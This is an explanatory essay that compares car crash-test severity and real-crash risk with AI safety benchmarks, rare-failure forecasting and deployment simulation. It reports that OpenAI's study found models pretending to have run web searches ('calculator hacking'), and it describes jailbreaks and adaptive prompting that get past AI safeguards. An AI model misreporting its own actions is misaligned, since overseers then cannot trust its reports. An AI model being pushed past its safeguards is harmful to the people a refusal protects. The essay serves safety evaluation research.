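The evidence mostly supports this objection. McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger budget helped far more than split runs on FrontierMath, while split runs helped more on HealthBench. The direction of an effect can also vary between models. Splitting the budget into ten runs raised the average FrontierMath score but lowered the scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, although with only 12 problems, a single problem could account for the difference.

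The conditions also affect each other. Safeguards that refuse 91.5% of requests would stop most people who try only once, but if chance alone decided which requests got through, someone with 20 tries would have an 83% chance of getting at least one through.

Money is the most promising candidate for a common scale, because attempts, time and computing power all cost money. A test could measure whether a model can break into a given network for less than $500. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61% lower than its predecessor's on the same network, so a test with a fixed budget becomes more severe each time models become cheaper to run. It is also hard to put a price on the absence of a security team.

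Another option is to run a fixed set of older models on every new test. If they all do worse on the new network than on the old one, the new network is harder, at least for models like them. This method stops working once every old model scores zero, because a slightly harder network and a vastly harder one would then produce the same scores.

Crash tests don't fit on a single scale of severity either, since IIHS's small-overlap test is harder than its older frontal test at the same speed. IIHS states the speed, overlap and barrier for each test and grades cars on each one separately, so it didn't need to convert a smaller overlap into an equivalent increase in speed.

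AI testers can do the same, and they can still rank some tests. If two tests differ in only one condition, and the effect of that condition is clear, testers can tell which is harder. For example, Zero Energy would be harder for the model with a security team on duty than without one. When some differences make a test harder and others make it easier, as may be true of Irregular's tests and the institute's, there is no general way to say which test is harder.

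McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score at several budgets instead of one. This resembles crashing the same type of car at 40, 50 and 56 mph to find the speed at which its protection fails. Testers could also vary the safeguards, the defenders and the starting access, one at a time. Building a test range takes a long time, but each additional run costs a few hundred dollars, whereas each crash test destroys a car.

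## Matching a crash test to the crashes that injure people

AI testers can run a test at many severity levels, but they can't learn from the runs alone which levels matter in real use. Car safety researchers look for the answer in records of real crashes. Those records were too poor to use in 1970, and when NHTSA chose 35 mph for its rating test, it relied mainly on what a good car could survive. With better records, researchers can now check that choice by working out how many injuries happen in crashes like the test and whether people in cars with good scores are more likely to survive.

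### How investigators count crashes

The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) is NHTSA's census of fatal crashes on US public roads since 1975. It records who died, which vehicle they were in and whether they wore a seat belt, but it doesn't estimate how violent the crash was. It also leaves out crashes that everyone survived, so it can't show how risky a given kind of crash is.

Calculating a risk also requires knowing the exposure, or how often people are in that kind of crash. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes a current case in which this number is missing. Federal rules require operators of automated cars to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the official reports alone. Waymo publishes its own mileage.

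NHTSA's sampled investigations fill part of the gap. The Crashworthiness Data System (NASS-CDS) ran until 2015, and the Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS) replaced it. Investigators sample police-reported crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, then examine the vehicles and injuries in detail. Analysts weight each case by the number of similar crashes it represents. In one analysis in GAO's *Highway Safety* (1995), a report by Congress's auditors, 131 drivers represented 23,514. With weights that large, a few unusual cases can shift a national estimate.

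Investigators usually estimate delta-V from the wreck. They measure how far the metal has crushed and enter this into a computer program with the vehicles' weights and stiffness. The program calculates how much energy the metal absorbed and how much each vehicle's velocity changed. Many newer cars also have event data recorders, which measure the velocity change directly.

Researchers classify each person by their worst injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Here "serious" means grade 3 or above and "severe" means grade 4 or above, and both categories include deaths. In 2018, the injury researchers Viano and Parenteau found that about 3% of belted drivers died when their worst injury was grade 3, compared with 17% at grade 4 and 40% at grade 5.

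### Exposure times risk

The number of injuries at a given delta-V, *v*, is the number of people in such crashes multiplied by the risk to each of them:

injuries(*v*) = exposure(*v*) × risk(*v*)

*Frontal NCAP performance and field injury over 40 years* (2024), David Viano's study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers belted occupants in American frontal crashes from 1994 to 2015. The sample represents 9.7 million people, of whom about 27,000 were severely injured. Some numbers in the table come directly from the study, and the rest are calculated from its totals.

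| Delta-V | Share of people exposed | Risk of severe injury | Share of severe injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 mph | 89% | 0.09% | 29.4% |
| 20–25 mph | 7.2% | 0.64% | 16.6% |
| 25–30 mph | 2.2% | 1.1% | 8.6% |
| 30–35 mph | 0.7% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 35–40 mph | 0.33% | 7.3% | 8.6% |
| Over 40 mph | 0.3% | 22% | 24.8% |

A person in a crash at 35 to 40 mph was about 11 times as likely to suffer a severe injury as a person in a crash at 20 to 25 mph. But about 22 times as many people were in the slower crashes, so those crashes caused roughly twice as many severe injuries.

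NHTSA's 35 mph wall test belongs in the 35–40 mph row because the car's rebound raises the delta-V to about 39 mph. Only 0.33% of the belted occupants were in such crashes, but they suffered 8.6% of the severe injuries, so their risk was about 26 times the average (8.6/0.33). More than 91% of severe injuries happened outside this delta-V range.

Viano concludes that the test lacks relevance to real crashes. The 91% figure supports this less than it seems to, because severe injuries are spread so evenly across speeds that any 5 mph band would leave out the great majority of them.

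The boundaries between the bands are also uncertain. In 2004, Gabler, Hampton and Hinch compared the program's estimates with data from event data recorders in General Motors cars and found that the program underestimated delta-V by about 20%. If that error applied to every crash, a true 39 mph crash would appear in the records at about 31 mph, in a band with 12% of the severe injuries. A later version of the program raised its estimates by about 8%, which would correct part of the error.

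The share may also be small partly because the test worked. In records from 1988 to 1991, belted drivers in crashes at 35 to 40 mph had a 14.1% risk of severe injury, nearly twice the later figure. If the risk had stayed that high, crashes in this band would have accounted for about 15% of severe injuries. Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes* describes a similar pattern in an IIHS review. Of the belted people seriously injured in frontal crashes, only 6% had been in full-width impacts like the NCAP test, and none of those died. The article suggests that the share would probably have been higher 20 or 30 years earlier, before carmakers designed for the test.

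### From a dummy reading to a probability

Crash records show the risk only in cars that are already on the road. For a new design, engineers have to estimate it from dummy readings with an injury risk curve, which usually has the logistic form:

*p*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(*a* − *bx*))

Here *x* is the reading and *p* is the probability of injury. Researchers fit the constants *a* and *b* to laboratory tests. The curve rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off towards 1, because some people can withstand much more than others. It reaches 50% where *x* = *a*/*b*, and a larger *b* makes the curve steeper.

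For severe chest injuries, NHTSA has used a curve with *a* = 4.3425 and *b* = 0.063, where *x* is chest acceleration in multiples of gravity. At 40 g the exponent is 4.3425 − 2.52 = 1.82, so *p* = 1/(1 + 6.19), or 14%. The risk is 36% at 60 g, the limit in older versions of Standard 208, and reaches 50% at 69 g. A car that just met the old limit was therefore far from safe in such a crash, and only slightly safer than one that just missed it.

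The formula overstates risk at the low end. The curve gives a 1.3% risk of severe injury even for a chest that doesn't accelerate at all, more than four times the average risk in the 1994–2015 crashes. This hardly matters for a 35 mph test, but it would seriously distort estimates for the slow crashes that most people have. Laboratory data are also scarce for mild impacts. Viano calculates that the average risk in a frontal crash corresponds to a head injury reading of 137, and only three of the head impacts behind two widely used curves had readings below 300.

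If the curves were reliable at every level, engineers could test a design at several speeds, convert the readings into risks, multiply each risk by the exposure at that speed and add up the results. Horsch described this method in 1987. It would show whether a new design reduces injuries overall, which a test at one speed can't do.

### Five decades of cars in the same test

Viano compared 31 NCAP tests of small and midsize cars from about 1980 to 2020 to find out whether designing cars for the 35 mph test had made people safer. The structures had improved greatly. The firewall moved back by an average of 235 mm in the oldest group and 17 mm in the newest. The dummies' head and chest readings had made most of their improvement by 1990 and had changed little since 2000.

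In real frontal crashes, however, the risk of serious injury to belted drivers was 1.66% in cars from model years 1961 to 1989 and 1.39% in those from 2010 to 2021. For belted front passengers, it was 1.52% and 1.42%. Viano sees no meaningful change over 50 model years and argues that for the past 20 years manufacturers have merely been tuning belts and airbags to earn crash-test stars.

The data are too imprecise to support such a strong conclusion. The drivers' risk was 16% lower in the newer cars, but the standard errors of the two figures are 0.37 and 0.33 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 75% to a rise of about 40%, so the records are compatible with no improvement or a very large one.

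The study also contains evidence that cars became safer in fast crashes. At every delta-V above 35 mph, the risk of severe injury was about half as high in the 1994–2015 records as in those from 1988 to 1991. Viano calculates that this prevented 9,144 severe injuries, but that higher risks in slower crashes added 8,959, cancelling almost all of the gain. For crashes below 20 mph, he assumed the same ratio of earlier to later risk that he had found at somewhat higher speeds. That assumption accounts for more than half of the additional injuries.

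Viano spent much of his career at General Motors and later worked as a consultant. Chantal Parenteau, his co-author on the 2018 study, analyzed the crash data on serious injuries for him. Her CV, Parenteau (2026), lists jobs at several engineering consultancies, including Viano's firm ProBiomechanics, and at Delphi, General Motors' former parts business. Viano declared no conflict of interest and acknowledged no sponsor. He writes that he had supported the 35 mph test and did the study to see what it had achieved in 40 years.

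### Whether good scores predict survival

Death rates for different models are a poor guide to how well the cars protect people, because different kinds of people drive them. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, points out that in the late 1980s the Chevrolet Corvette had almost nine times as many deaths per registered car as the Volvo 740/760. Adjusting for the drivers' age and sex doesn't remove the problem. The Chevrolet Nova and the four-door Toyota Corolla were essentially the same car, but the Nova's adjusted death rate was about a third higher.

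Kahane, who worked for NHTSA, avoided this problem by studying head-on collisions between two cars. Both drivers are in the same crash, so it doesn't matter which one drove more carefully. In FARS he found 396 fatal collisions in which both drivers wore belts and NHTSA had tested both models or close equivalents. He then compared the number of drivers who died with the number expected from the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes.

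In 125 of the collisions, one car's driver dummy had recorded more than 56 g in the chest in its crash test and the other's had not. In the cars with the higher readings, 80 drivers died, compared with 68.2 expected, and in the others 74 died, compared with 77.6 expected. The risk of death was therefore 19% lower in the cars with the lower readings, because 1 − (74/80)/(77.6/68.2) = 0.19. Head injury readings and forces on the thigh bones gave similar results. Overall, Kahane estimated that when two cars of equal weight collide, the driver of a car with good scores is 15% to 25% less likely to die than the driver of a car with poor scores.

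This is the strongest evidence that the scores reflected safety in real crashes, although the effect is probably slightly overstated. Kahane chose the 56 g boundary because it produced the largest difference in a sample of about that size, and boundaries chosen this way tend to show smaller differences in new data. He also found no significant difference in the risk of death between cars with exceptionally good scores and cars with average ones.

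GAO found a similar result using a different method, comparing death rates per registered car. The fifth of models with the worst scores had significantly higher death rates than the rest, but the other four fifths did not differ significantly from each other. The ratings could therefore have helped a buyer in the early 1990s avoid the worst models, but would have been little help in choosing among the others.

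Studies of IIHS's tests support the same conclusion. Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, studied collisions between a car rated Good in the 40% overlap test and a car of the same type rated Poor. In head-on crashes, the odds of death were 74% lower for the driver of the Good car (95% confidence interval 28% to 91%). For all crashes, the estimate was 34% and not statistically significant. Teoh and Lund (2011) found that drivers of cars with a Good side rating were 70% less likely to die in a side crash than drivers of cars rated Poor. For the small-overlap test, Teoh and Monfort (2023) found a difference of only 12%.

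IIHS has also estimated that its tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024 (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026, *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*). The estimate is the number of additional people who would have died if the proportion of cars rated Good had stayed where it was when each test began. The calculation uses deaths per registered vehicle and doesn't adjust for vehicle weight or for the driver's age and sex, so it has the same weakness as the comparison between the Corvette and the Volvo. The researchers note that most of their effects are close to those in earlier studies that did adjust. Still, IIHS was evaluating its own program, as NHTSA was in Kahane's study, and the total is best read as a rough estimate.

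### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Kahane counted deaths, while Viano's comparison of model years counted serious injuries, including many broken limbs. If a better car means that someone breaks a leg instead of dying, Kahane's figures improve, but Viano's stay the same because both outcomes count as serious.

A study that ignores vehicle weight may also make the rating look more informative than it is, because heavier cars protect their own occupants better in collisions with other cars and have tended to do better in the wall test too. Among the first cars in NCAP, those that met the injury limits were 160 kg heavier on average than those that failed, although with only 13 cars the difference could be due to chance. Kahane adjusted for weight, so weight can't easily explain his result. Weight is a bigger problem for comparisons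 between model years, because small and midsize cars gained about 435 kg between 1980 and 2020 and the vehicles they collided with changed as well.

Researchers also have few crashes that match the test. Few Americans wore seat belts in the early 1980s, when Grush, Marsh and South compared the first NCAP results with death rates. They found 207 driver deaths per million registered cars a year in models that met the head injury limit and 217 in those that didn't. When GAO used the sampled investigations, which include delta-V, it had 46 belted drivers in single-car crashes and 131 in two-car crashes. Delta-V strongly predicted which drivers died or went to hospital, but the test scores predicted this significantly in only one of the four analyses. With so few drivers, GAO could easily have missed a 20% difference in risk.

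The age of the cars probably matters most. In Kahane's study, 49% of models from 1979 to 1982 had poor combined scores, compared with 9% of those from 1987 to 1991. The risk of death in head-on collisions fell by 24% over the same period, mostly in the early years. Once nearly every car does reasonably well, differences in score predict much less. The evidence is consistent with the test having helped to remove dangerous designs in its first decade or so, but there is little sign that higher scores among already good cars have saved many lives since.

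Cars may still have improved. *Do older vehicles affect occupants of all ages equally?* cites NHTSA analyses that, in contrast to Viano's result, found worse injuries among occupants of older vehicles or earlier model years. But an old car may have worn parts as well as an old design, and other tests and technologies could account for much of the improvement.

### Three rules for choosing a level

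One way to choose a test level is to copy the most frequent crash. Ingenia's *How crashing cars can help us make them safer* describes how Thatcham Research, a British test centre, does this with low-speed crashes that would rarely injure anyone. Insurers learn from these tests how much everyday bumps cost to repair, which encourages manufacturers to make cars that are cheaper to mend. The rule works badly for preventing injuries, because crashes under 20 mph account for 89% of exposure in Viano's data but only 29% of severe injuries.

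Another rule is to pick the type of crash that causes the most total harm, measured as its frequency multiplied by its usual severity. Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues (2024) applied this rule to automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when it detects an imminent collision, in *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations*. The researchers, from the insurer Swiss Re and Stanford University, argue that Euro NCAP chooses its braking scenarios mainly by frequency and so misses rarer, more damaging crashes. They sorted collisions in Swiss Re's accident records into types and scored each type by its frequency and average damage.

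The resulting tests generally used higher speeds than Euro NCAP's. A car approached a stationary vehicle at 55 to 125 km/h, compared with 10 to 80 km/h in Euro NCAP's tests. They also included hazards such as a tyre or a pallet in the road. The final scores used the same weights, so a car gained more by avoiding a common and destructive collision than a rare or trivial one. Outsiders can't check the weights, because the accident records and the scoring model belong to Swiss Re. Luminar, which makes lidar sensors, paid for the study, and a prototype that relied on lidar alone did best in most scenarios. The researchers say that Luminar had no part in the design or analysis.

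How severe a frontal crash test should be depends on which harm the testers count. The average delta-V for severe injuries was 26 mph, and Viano recommends that designers start from that figure. Kahane notes that the 35 mph test produces a delta-V close to the average in fatal frontal crashes. A regulator who wants to prevent severe injuries could therefore choose a much slower test than one who wants to prevent deaths, even if both follow the same rule and use sound data.

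The total-harm rule can also lead to testing crashes that no design could make survivable. A third rule avoids this: test the hardest crash in which design still makes a difference. NHTSA did roughly this when it crashed the Citations at three speeds. This limit rises as cars improve. Above 45 mph, the risk of severe injury was 57% in the 1988–1991 records and 28% in those from 1994 to 2015. If better design caused even half of that fall, design still matters well above the speed of the rating test. A test can also become too easy to separate better cars from worse ones. IIHS dropped its roof-strength test in 2022 after virtually every vehicle had earned a Good rating.

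Testers can combine the last two rules by multiplying exposure by the harm that a better design could prevent, instead of by the harm itself. This favours crashes that are reasonably common, dangerous and survivable. It will rarely identify a single best test speed, because severe injuries occur across such a wide range of speeds, so there is a good case for testing at more than one.

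## Estimating real-world risk from an AI test

To estimate an AI system's real-world risk by multiplying exposure by risk, a tester needs to know how often the system fails under each condition, how often real users create that condition, and how much harm each failure does. Most AI safety tests measure only the failure rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of replies that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm severity, and 14 of those justify the levels, for example with earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on the developers' judgment or a language model's labels, or give no reason.

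In a pass–fail score, a crude insult can count as much as a reply that helps someone build a weapon. The score also leaves out exposure, so a failure that thousands of people encounter every day counts the same as one that hardly anyone encounters.

### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for exposure, which they call calibrated frequency:

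calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into a category. The paper illustrates the formula with refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with older ChatGPT models. The table shows the results for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, converted to failures per 100,000 queries. It follows the paper's appendix because a table in the main text swaps some of the sexual content and violence figures.

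| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

The model refused requests for sexual and violent content about equally often, but the expected number of failures is almost ten times as high for sexual content because people ask for it much more often.

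The multiplication is reliable only if the benchmark's requests resemble real ones in the same category. They may not, because benchmark writers look for clear violations, while many real requests are milder or more ambiguous. Multiplying the injury risk in a 35 mph crash test by the number of frontal crashes at all speeds would be a similar mistake. Yu and colleagues use the figures to show that prevalence matters and don't present them as precise estimates of risk.

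Yu and colleagues include the size of the harm in a second example, which estimates what copyright failures might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries a day, or 3.65 million queries a year. About 1% of real queries are jailbreak attempts, GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of copyright jailbreak tests, roughly 0.2% of alleged infringements end up in court, and a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to $10,000. They had no figure for the share of jailbreak attempts that concern copyright, so they assumed that all of them do.

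The $31,591 figure is a geometric mean, which gives little weight to the largest awards. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and so is the expected cost. A few very expensive cases can therefore make up most of the expected harm even when the typical case is mild.

Exposure also depends on the product's popularity. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A regulator could use that figure to decide which product to examine first, but it doesn't mean that a given teenager is 14 times safer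 with Claude.

### What an AILuminate grade measures

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops standard tests for AI. It covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to bad financial advice. Contractors wrote the prompts, and a group of specialised models checks whether each reply breaks the rules (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). The share of replies that break the rules determines the grade.

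| Grade | Share of violating replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference |

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring relatively open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. Four of the five grades therefore depend on how a model compares with other models. If the reference system gives violating replies 2% of the time, a chatbot that does so 1.5% of the time gets a Good. If better small models later bring the reference down to 0.5%, the same chatbot gets a Poor without having changed. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and see this as a way to raise the standard over time. NHTSA's stars are relative too, but they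 compare estimated probabilities of injury.

The threshold for Excellent is absolute, but it isn't an estimate of real-world risk, because it applies to prompts that people wrote to provoke bad replies. A real user might send such a prompt every day or never.

MLCommons tuned the judging models to miss as few violations as possible, so they also flag many acceptable replies. Much of this error cancels out in the relative grades, because the same models judge the reference system, but not in the Excellent grade. If the judges wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 500, a flawless model would miss the threshold for Excellent. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* notes that no system earned an Excellent in version 1.0 of AILuminate or in the later jailbreak version.

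A relative grade is reasonable for a company choosing between chatbots, but it can't tell a regulator how many failures to expect.

### From a clean test to failures per day

Suppose testers send a chatbot 3,000 requests of a certain kind and it handles all of them safely. The true failure rate could still be above zero. To find a 95% upper bound, they look for the failure rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

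(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05

The solution is about 0.1%. A handy approximation for any clean test is 3 divided by the number of trials.

Now suppose the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 of them contains such a request. That makes 10,000 requests a day, so a failure rate of up to 0.1% means up to 10 failures a day. Suppose a second, harder kind of request appears in 1 in 10 million conversations, and the chatbot fails on 5% of these requests. It would then get 10 of them a day and fail once every two days on average.

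Whether the second kind matters more depends on how much worse its failures are. In the table, one failure on the common request counts as one unit of harm.

| | Common request | Rare, harder request |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 10,000 | 10 |
| Failure rate | Up to 0.1% | 5% |
| Failures per day | Up to 10 | 0.5 |
| Daily harm if a rare failure is 5 times as bad | Up to 10 | 2.5 |
| Daily harm if it is 20 times as bad | Up to 10 | 10 |
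| Daily harm if it is 100 times as bad | Up to 10 | 50 |

The order reverses when a failure on the rare request is more than 20 times as bad (10/0.5 = 20). If the common failure is a rude reply and the rare one leads to someone's death, the rare request clearly comes first.

The 10 failures a day are an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. With 30,000 failure-free trials instead of 3,000, the bound would fall to one failure a day, and the order would reverse at a ratio of 2.

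The estimate for the rare request is uncertain for a different reason, which is that the request's frequency is hard to measure. Testers who searched a random sample of a million conversations would probably find no such request. But finding none is compatible with a prevalence of up to 3 per million, which would mean 300 requests a day and 15 daily failures instead of 0.5. More test runs wouldn't narrow this range, because they don't show how often users make the request.

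Harm weights also need a scale on which a weight of 20 means 20 times as bad as a weight of 1, and most severity scales only rank outcomes. On the Abbreviated Injury Scale, belted drivers whose worst injury was grade 5 died about 13 times as often as those at grade 3, so a tester who used the grades as weights would give the worst injuries far too little weight. For their mental-health benchmark, Yu and colleagues asked experts to convert a clinical scale of 0 to 3 into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Experts may disagree about such weights, but publishing them lets readers check whether different weights would change the ranking.

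### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A test with a few thousand queries is tiny compared with 100 million conversations a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate this probability by sending the same query many times, or sometimes calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to words.

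Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴) of getting a harmful reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance (10⁻³). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.25 for the worst query in 10,000, a chance of 0.6%, and 1.69 for the worst in 100,000, a chance of 2%. A developer could then expect users to send, among 100,000 queries, one that gets a harmful reply one time in 50, even though no test query did so more than one time in 1,000.

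In mathematical terms, they convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*

Here 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least *ψ*. Extending the line to a larger *n* gives the forecast. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. The theory predicts that the tails of many distributions take one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel.

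The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, so they could forecast from a small sample and check the result against the rest. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes the share was 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. Underestimates are usually worse for safety than overestimates, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

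Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one specific harmful sentence. That probability is quick to calculate, but it excludes every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method was used to predict whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its attempts, and it was correct 75% of the time.

The method assumes that users will send the same mix of queries as the testers, only more. If they send other kinds, the forecast can fail. Similarly, no number of additional 40% overlap crash tests would have revealed the danger of small-overlap crashes. Jones and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies. They checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million conversations is a 100,000-fold increase.

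Estimating elicitation probabilities takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 500 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as 1/500 of a failure. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The technique requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

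Angell and colleagues also show that trying each request only once can be misleading. They sent five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When asked once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Innocuous changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so results from one wording are a poor guide to a whole category.

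The 2026 paper *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* instead describes fine-tuning a model so that its results on a small set of tasks accurately predict its worst results on a large one.

Even a precise probability may be a poor guide to real use. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. They work up to these rare replies in steps. If a tenth of prompts pass a first threshold, and a tenth of those also pass a second, then 1% pass both. The method can take as few as 200 queries and requires no access to the model's internals. But a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, so Eshra and colleagues warn readers not to treat the results as rates in deployment.

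### Where exposure data come from

Risk estimates usually lack the deployment distribution. Researchers outside the AI companies can get part of it from public collections such as WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for sharing their conversations. The conversations are old and mostly short. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about 67% of the conversations sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

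Surveys can supply the number of users. Yu and colleagues, for example, started from an estimate that 5.4 million American teenagers have used generative AI for mental-health advice. They still had to assume how often each teenager did so.

Developers have much better data in their own logs, although these also leave out some users. OpenAI uses its logs in a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes recent conversations with the current model, removes the last reply from each and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for known problems and looks for new ones. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

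Incident reports help find conditions that nobody thought to test. After a series of incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks and built new tests from the failures it had observed. It found that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use. IIHS developed its small-overlap test in much the same way.

AI incident reports can't give a failure rate because, like FARS (NHTSA's census of fatal crashes), they leave out the cases that went well. They also miss most cases of successful misuse, because criminals who get the help they want from a chatbot have no reason to report it.

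### Predictions checked against real use

OpenAI has compared its forecasts of model misbehaviour with what happened after release, which is rare in AI safety testing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or lying about using tools. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models.

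The forecasts were fairly good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Williams and colleagues also compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. When the rate of a problem changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts.

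A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each problem would be as common as in the previous model, did almost as well overall. The simulation's estimate was closer for 11 of the 20 problems, and the simpler forecast's was closer for the other 9. The simulation had a larger advantage on the 11 problems whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about before release. It was closer for 8 of them.

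The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with the same model. Most of the large errors remained, so the main cause was the simulated environment, not a change in what users asked. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

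The same grading model graded both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses a certain kind of lie, it misses it in both, and the forecast still looks accurate. The check therefore shows that OpenAI can predict what its grader will count, but not that it can predict harm. A crash researcher would have the same problem if the only evidence about injuries in real crashes came from dummies.

Outsiders can do a rougher version with public data. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared how often problems appeared in those replies with the rates in real ChatGPT use. Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the problems most closely tied to agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), because WildChat contains hardly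 any such work.

Simulating agents is harder because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm that testers want to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, using copies of the original files and records of past responses. A model then did no better than chance at telling real work from simulated work.

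None of this helps much with very rare failures. OpenAI says the limit of its method is about one case in 200,000 messages. The rare request in the worked example leads to a failure once in 200 million conversations, so a simulation of a million conversations would almost certainly miss it. Testers have to create such conditions deliberately and estimate separately how often they occur in real use.

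### When the user is an opponent

Frequency weighting gives almost no weight to a weakness that users rarely encounter. That is right for accidents and ordinary use, but it can be badly wrong for misuse. Malicious users of an AI system look for such weaknesses and exploit them, whereas no driver studies a car's weak points and then aims for a collision that hits them.

In the worked example, the rare request led to one failure every two days. Suppose the 10 people who send it each day are attackers, and each of them tries 20 times. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, about 64% of the attackers will succeed at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), or more than six people a day on average. If one of them then posts a wording that always works, the failure rate rises to nearly 100% and many more people may start sending the request. Exposure now depends on the failure rate, so testers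 can't measure the two separately and multiply them.

Models do worse on safety tests when testers act as attackers. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 of 39 text models got lower safety grades when testers used jailbreaks, and that the average safety score fell by about 20 percentage points. In a study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval adjusted its prompts in response to the model's replies. Ghosh and colleagues report that the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. They acknowledge that AILuminate leaves out expert attackers, who would get far more unsafe replies.

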